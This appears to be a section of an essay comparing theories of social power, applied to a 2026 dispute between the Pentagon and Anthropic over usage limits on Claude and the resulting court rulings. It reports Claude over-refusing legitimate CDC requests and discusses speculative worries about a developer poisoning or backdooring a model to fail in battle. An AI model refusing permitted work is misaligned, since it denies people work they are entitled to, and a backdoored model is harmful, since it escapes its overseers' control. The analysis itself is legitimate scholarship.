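### Does AI belong under cognition?

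In *Plough, Sword, and Book* (1988), the philosopher and anthropologist Ernest Gellner (1925–1995) divided human activity into production, coercion and cognition, which the three objects in the title represent. The last of these categories seems well suited to AI. DeLong, in *An Appreciation of: Ernst Gellner*, explains that Gellner followed all three through hunter-gatherer, agrarian and industrial societies. Heller, in *Gellner’s Fundamental Structure of History*, quotes a passage in which Gellner says he does not assume that any of them matters most.

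Gellner's category of cognition includes testable knowledge, so the chatbot that explains a blood test, which was hard to place in Mann's scheme, fits there. But the same model belongs under production when an insurer uses it to settle claims, and under coercion when an army uses it to help choose targets. Gellner classified activities, and a general-purpose model can be used in all of them.

AI might instead start a fourth stage of society. Gellner thought that each new productive base, such as farming or industry, gave societies radically different problems and constraints, and AI might do the same. He also thought that people can see the structure of history only with hindsight. The London Review of Books' *Plough, Sword and Book* says that people on the path to the modern world could neither see it nor conceive of it. If so, people in 2026 are badly placed to say whether a fourth stage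 has begun. In Gellner's scheme, as in Runciman's, a new stage wouldn't need a fourth category.

We may learn more about AI from Gellner's view of how cognition became separate than from the category itself. Macfarlane (2002) explains that Gellner saw this separation as part of a wider change, in which modern societies tried to separate and balance the pursuit of power, wealth, social warmth and meaning. People had to make cognition separate, and a scholar gained independence when he could follow the evidence without first asking a king, a patron or a priest.

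AI could partly reverse this. The companies that answer questions for hundreds of millions of people are trying to make money from them, and in June 2026 a government decided who could use two of the most capable models. If most people came to rely on a few such companies for what they know, cognition would again depend heavily on wealth and office. For now, people can check a chatbot's answer against a book, a colleague or a rival company's model.

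In that case, AI would reduce the number of separate powers instead of adding one. Poggi was not writing about AI in *Forms of Power*, but he worried that one kind of power might absorb the others, and he thought the Soviet Union had shown how much damage this could do. He also saw a milder version of the danger in the spread of marketing to almost everything. By his rule, a government that used AI to run the economy, tell people what was true and police them would have all three kinds of power, not a fourth, and nobody outside it would have enough of any of them to resist.

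## Do the four schemes agree about a real case?

In early 2026 the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop two limits on how the American military could use Claude. Anthropic refused, and the government tried to bar the company from all federal work. The dispute is a good test of the four schemes because court records describe what each side could and could not do to the other.

### Two limits in a contract

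The most detailed account is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. Anthropic's terms allowed the military to use Claude for foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon raised no security concerns about these terms at the time. It granted Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting and, in July 2025, signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

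That fall, Pentagon officials asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He also offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier.

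The Pentagon argued that the law, not a vendor, should limit the military. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, later wrote in a post quoted by MeriTalk that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". Amodei had said much the same, that the department makes military decisions rather than private companies. They disagreed about whether a supplier takes part in those decisions when it sets conditions on its product.

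Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" but said he had many other vendors, none of which would ever hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree and threatened it with two penalties that were hard to reconcile. He could label the company a supply-chain risk, excluding it as a danger to national security, or invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions, on the ground that the country needed it.

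Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, about an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic, and on March 3 he formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On March 4, Emil Michael, the official whose memo justified the designation, emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal.

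### What the courts decided

Hegseth had relied on two different laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Judge Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticizing it and had denied it a fair hearing. Michael warned in his memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The government didn't rebut Anthropic's evidence that it could do neither. Once a model is running on the Pentagon's systems, Anthropic can't alter it, shut it down or see what users ask it.

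The government then raised a narrower concern, that Anthropic might secretly "poison" a later version. Judge Lin answered that many technology suppliers could try the same thing, and that the Pentagon tests every new model before using it. In her view, Anthropic differed from other suppliers only because it had asked questions and explained its refusal in public.

By contrast, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined in April to suspend the designation made under the other law, a 2018 statute on procurement security. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges weighed one company's financial losses against the danger of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war. On September 25 the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

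Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion at length. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law covers anyone who might manipulate a product to deny its function, whatever their motive. He reasoned that Anthropic shapes each new version of Claude through training, and that the military can't keep using old models "trapped in amber". Judge Karen Henderson dissented because she thought Congress meant deceptive sabotage, not an honest contract term that the government dislikes. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the secretary's demands or risk the same label.

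The two rulings can both stand because the laws define a supply-chain risk differently. But Judge Lin thought the government was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit majority thought it was reacting to the company's refusal to accept a contract term.

On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in late November.

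### What kind of power did each side use?

Anthropic influences what people do with the commercial version of Claude by training the model, running safeguards that can step in during use, and making customers agree to a usage policy. Claude Gov had no safeguards that could intervene, and Anthropic could not enforce the usage policy by technical means. The two limits were only promises in a contract, so the quarrel was much more about the right to decide what a model is for than about the ability to shape its behavior.

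A smaller incident shows what the ability to shape behavior can do. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency. Anthropic had trained the model with the general public in mind, and that training hindered government scientists, though nobody at the company had reviewed their requests and rejected them. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

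Judge Lin's findings mostly concern the model that Anthropic had already delivered, while Judge Katsas was thinking about the next one. Both seem right about how the technology works. Once the Pentagon was using a copy of Claude, Anthropic had almost no control over it and couldn't lock the Pentagon out, although its earlier design choices still limited what the Pentagon could do with the model. Anthropic had a great deal of control over the replacement, which the Pentagon might need it to build.

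The government could respond with two kinds of power, as a customer and as a sovereign. Judge Lin accepted that it was free to stop buying Claude, but she called its measures an exercise of "sovereign power, not contractual power" because they went far beyond ending a contract. Federal agencies began dropping Claude within hours. More than 100 corporate customers contacted Anthropic with doubts about dealing with it, and the company estimated that the measures could cost it billions of dollars in 2026.

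The table gives each scheme's answer. The placements are inferences from the theorists' definitions.

| Scheme | Anthropic's power from the model it supplied | The government's power over Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Mann's four sources | Economic, because Anthropic could refuse to sell except on its own terms. | Political and economic, because officials used the state's rules and its purchasing but no troops. |
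| Weber's class, status and party | Class power, because Anthropic owned something that the Pentagon wanted to buy. | Power over both class and status, because the measures threatened Anthropic's sales and its good name. |
| Weber's domination | None, because the Pentagon had no duty to obey Anthropic. | Legal authority over the agencies, which obeyed, but not over Anthropic's contract terms, because it refused to change them. |
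| Runciman's three means | Economic, because Anthropic's only hold over the Pentagon was access to a product. | Coercive and economic, because force ultimately stands behind the law and the government also withheld its business. |
| Giddens's two resources | Mainly allocative, because a model is a thing, but slightly authoritative, because its training limits what officials can do with it. | Mainly authoritative, because the government directed what agencies and contractors did. |

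The schemes agree more about Anthropic than about the government. Runciman's coercive power includes both a ban on buying software and an air strike, whereas Mann would put them in separate categories. Mann's distinction is useful here because the Pentagon used none of its military power against Anthropic, even though the dispute was about how the armed forces may fight. It relied on procurement law, as a civilian ministry might have done.

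Weber's concept of status gives more weight than the other schemes do to the public disgrace in this case. The designation officially treated Anthropic as an adversary of the United States. Judge Lin compared it to a 1971 case about a law that let officials post the names of heavy drinkers and bar others from selling them liquor. In both cases the government combined a public disgrace with the loss of a legal right. Mann could call the disgrace ideological power, but Weber's term is more exact because the government was attacking the company's honor, not trying to change what people believe about the world.

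Weber's theory of domination also explains why Anthropic refused in February but complied the same day with an export control order in June. The Commerce Department issued the June order under the powers of its office. In February Hegseth was demanding that Anthropic sign a contract, which a company may normally refuse to do. His ban on doing business with Anthropic exceeded the powers of his office, and government lawyers later conceded that no statute authorized it. Defense contractors began to reconsider their use of Claude anyway, so he had power over them in Weber's broad sense, though he had no legal authority to give them that order.

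### If equally good models were free

If anyone could download a model as good as Claude, the Pentagon could run it on its own machines, train it further and ignore Anthropic's terms. Hegseth talked as though he were almost in this position already when he claimed to have many other vendors. But he also allowed up to six months to phase Claude out and threatened to compel Anthropic to supply it, so replacing it can't have been easy.

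Anthropic would lose most of the power listed for it in the table. For Mann and Runciman, it would have much less economic power because it could no longer make anyone accept its terms. Its weights would no longer be one of Weber's transferable monopolies. Giddens would still count them as an allocative resource, but they would give nobody an advantage. The owners of chips would keep their power because a free model still needs expensive hardware. Ownership would be an even more ordinary case of economic power than it is now.

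The government's power would change too. It could use its own copy as it liked, but it would find it much harder to decide who else had one. The export control order of June 2026 worked because Anthropic could switch off access for everyone, but officials can't recall a file that thousands of people have already copied.

Free models would not remove the ability to shape behavior, because somebody would still have trained them. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model. If the Pentagon could find and undo whatever a free model's developer had trained into it, it would have the ability to shape the model's behavior. If it could not, the developer would keep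 some influence over the military without a contract, a payment or any right to be consulted.

This influence is harder to classify than Anthropic's because it does not depend on selling anything. If the developer had given the model a political slant, Mann would call the influence ideological, like a popular textbook writer's. If the developer had hidden a way to make the model fail in battle, Mann would presumably call it military, and Runciman would call it coercive. Giddens could classify it most easily, because anyone who shapes what officials can do has some authoritative resources, whether or not they are paid. None of them would need a new category. But a developer who got her way like this without wealth, office or a following would come close to being the evidence needed for a fifth source of power.

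### If AI could replace nearly everyone

Now suppose the best models are not free but can do the work of nearly all officials and soldiers, and the government still gets them from Anthropic. A contract term about autonomous warfare would then determine whether the country could use most of its army, rather than just limit one product.

President Trump's order in February took effect because people carried it out. Staff at the State Department, for example, received instructions to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". If Claude did their jobs, the president would have to order Claude to remove itself, and whether it complied would depend partly on how Anthropic had trained it. Enforcing Judge Lin's ruling would raise a similar problem, since courts also rely on officials to obey them.

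Weber's answer about domination would change most clearly, because ruling with hardly any staff would be a new form of it. Anthropic would own part of the means of administration, much as a medieval knight owned his horse and armor. A government that relied on Anthropic in this way would have a strong reason to take over the weights and the training. Class would cover less of society, because most people might have nothing left to sell in a market.

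In Mann's scheme, Anthropic would add a share of military and political power to its economic power, because its models would make up much of the army and the civil service. Control of AI might become a new source of power, although Mann could still object that citizens would obey for familiar reasons, such as fear of violence.

Giddens's two kinds of resource would be harder to tell apart, since buying chips would have the same effect as raising an army. Runciman's scheme would be the easiest to adapt, because he could add new modes of coercion and production and keep his three kinds of power.

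Both changes could also happen together. Anthropic would then have no veto, because the government could run a free model instead. Power would move to whoever owned the chips, factories and weapons, and in most countries that might well be the state. The influence of a company like Anthropic in a largely automated state therefore depends on whether anyone else can supply an equally good model.

### Does a new actor mean a new source?

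Two recent classifications written for AI sort the same case differently. In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society. Their main precedent is the corporation, which people came to treat as an actor because it was practical to negotiate with companies, regulate them and hold them responsible, not because anyone thought a company had a soul. In their view, an AI system might qualify because it has clear boundaries and produces outputs that people can contest, while a market doesn't because it has no identifiable center that makes decisions. They call this a functional claim, which does not require AI to be conscious.

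Claude had some of the qualities on their list. Its workings were opaque enough to worry two appeals judges, and the Pentagon used it so widely that removing it would take months. But nobody in the dispute treated Claude as a party. Officials negotiated with Amodei, tested the model and punished the company. A corporation can sign contracts, sue and lose its reputation, and Anthropic itself did or risked all of these. The comparison with corporations therefore counts against calling Claude an actor in this case.

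The dispute fits the paper's five kinds of power well without a fourth actor. Anthropic's sales involved economic power, the government's orders involved authoritative power, and the weapons involved physical power. Claude's analysis of foreign intelligence gave the Pentagon epistemic power, and the attacks on Anthropic's patriotism were an attempt at narrative power.

In *The AI Power Disparity Index* (2025), Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues propose measuring the power of the groups that shape AI, excluding any power that algorithms themselves might have. Their index would combine several dimensions of power, including, in rough terms, its bases (what a group's power rests on), means (how the group uses it), scope (what it covers) and degree (how strong it is). The index has no scores yet. Kim and colleagues suggest that experts from companies, government, universities and civil society choose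 the indicators through repeated rounds of anonymous surveys.

The four dimensions make the imbalance in the dispute easy to see. Anthropic's power rested on its weights and its skill at training. It used a contract, and its demands covered two uses of one product. The Pentagon rejected those demands. The government's power rested on law and a huge budget. It used a designation and a boycott, which threatened all of the company's federal business and some of its private business, possibly costing it billions of dollars.

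The index would still miss part of what happened, because it covers only power over others. It leaves out what Mann calls collective power, such as what the Pentagon and Anthropic could do together before they fell out. Kim and colleagues also report that reducing power to a single number is a common mistake in measuring it, and readers of any composite index will be tempted to do the same.

Neither classification adds a source of power to Mann's list. A new actor can draw on an old source. Trade unions were a new actor in the nineteenth century, but their power was economic because it came from withholding labor. Nuclear weapons, by contrast, changed what governments could do to one another without adding a new kind of actor. So Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues could be right that society has a fourth actor even if Mann is right that there are only four sources. The index adds neither an actor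 nor a source, and it could record that Anthropic's power rests on model weights without settling whether weights are a new kind of resource.

### Where the schemes part from Mann's

The schemes of Weber, Runciman, Giddens and Mann lead to the same account of most of the dispute as it happened. Under all four, Anthropic's bargaining position came from owning a product, and the government did more than a dissatisfied customer could. Both sides' power can be described in each scheme without adding a new kind of power. All four also imply that free models would weaken Anthropic's hold over its customers.

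Unlike Mann, neither Runciman nor Giddens puts armies in a category separate from government. This made little difference in February 2026 because the Pentagon used no force. It would matter far more in an automated state that depended on a private supplier. Mann could say that the company had gained military power while elected officials kept much of their political power. Runciman would have to say that both had coercive power, which hides this split, the most worrying thing about the arrangement.

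The schemes also differ on how to classify the ability to shape a model's behavior. Mann and Giddens can treat it as strengthening several powers at once, Runciman would classify each use separately, and Weber's categories of class, status and party would mostly leave it out. In the dispute, this ability came up mostly as a worry about future versions of Claude, so the schemes could differ on it and still describe the events in nearly the same way.
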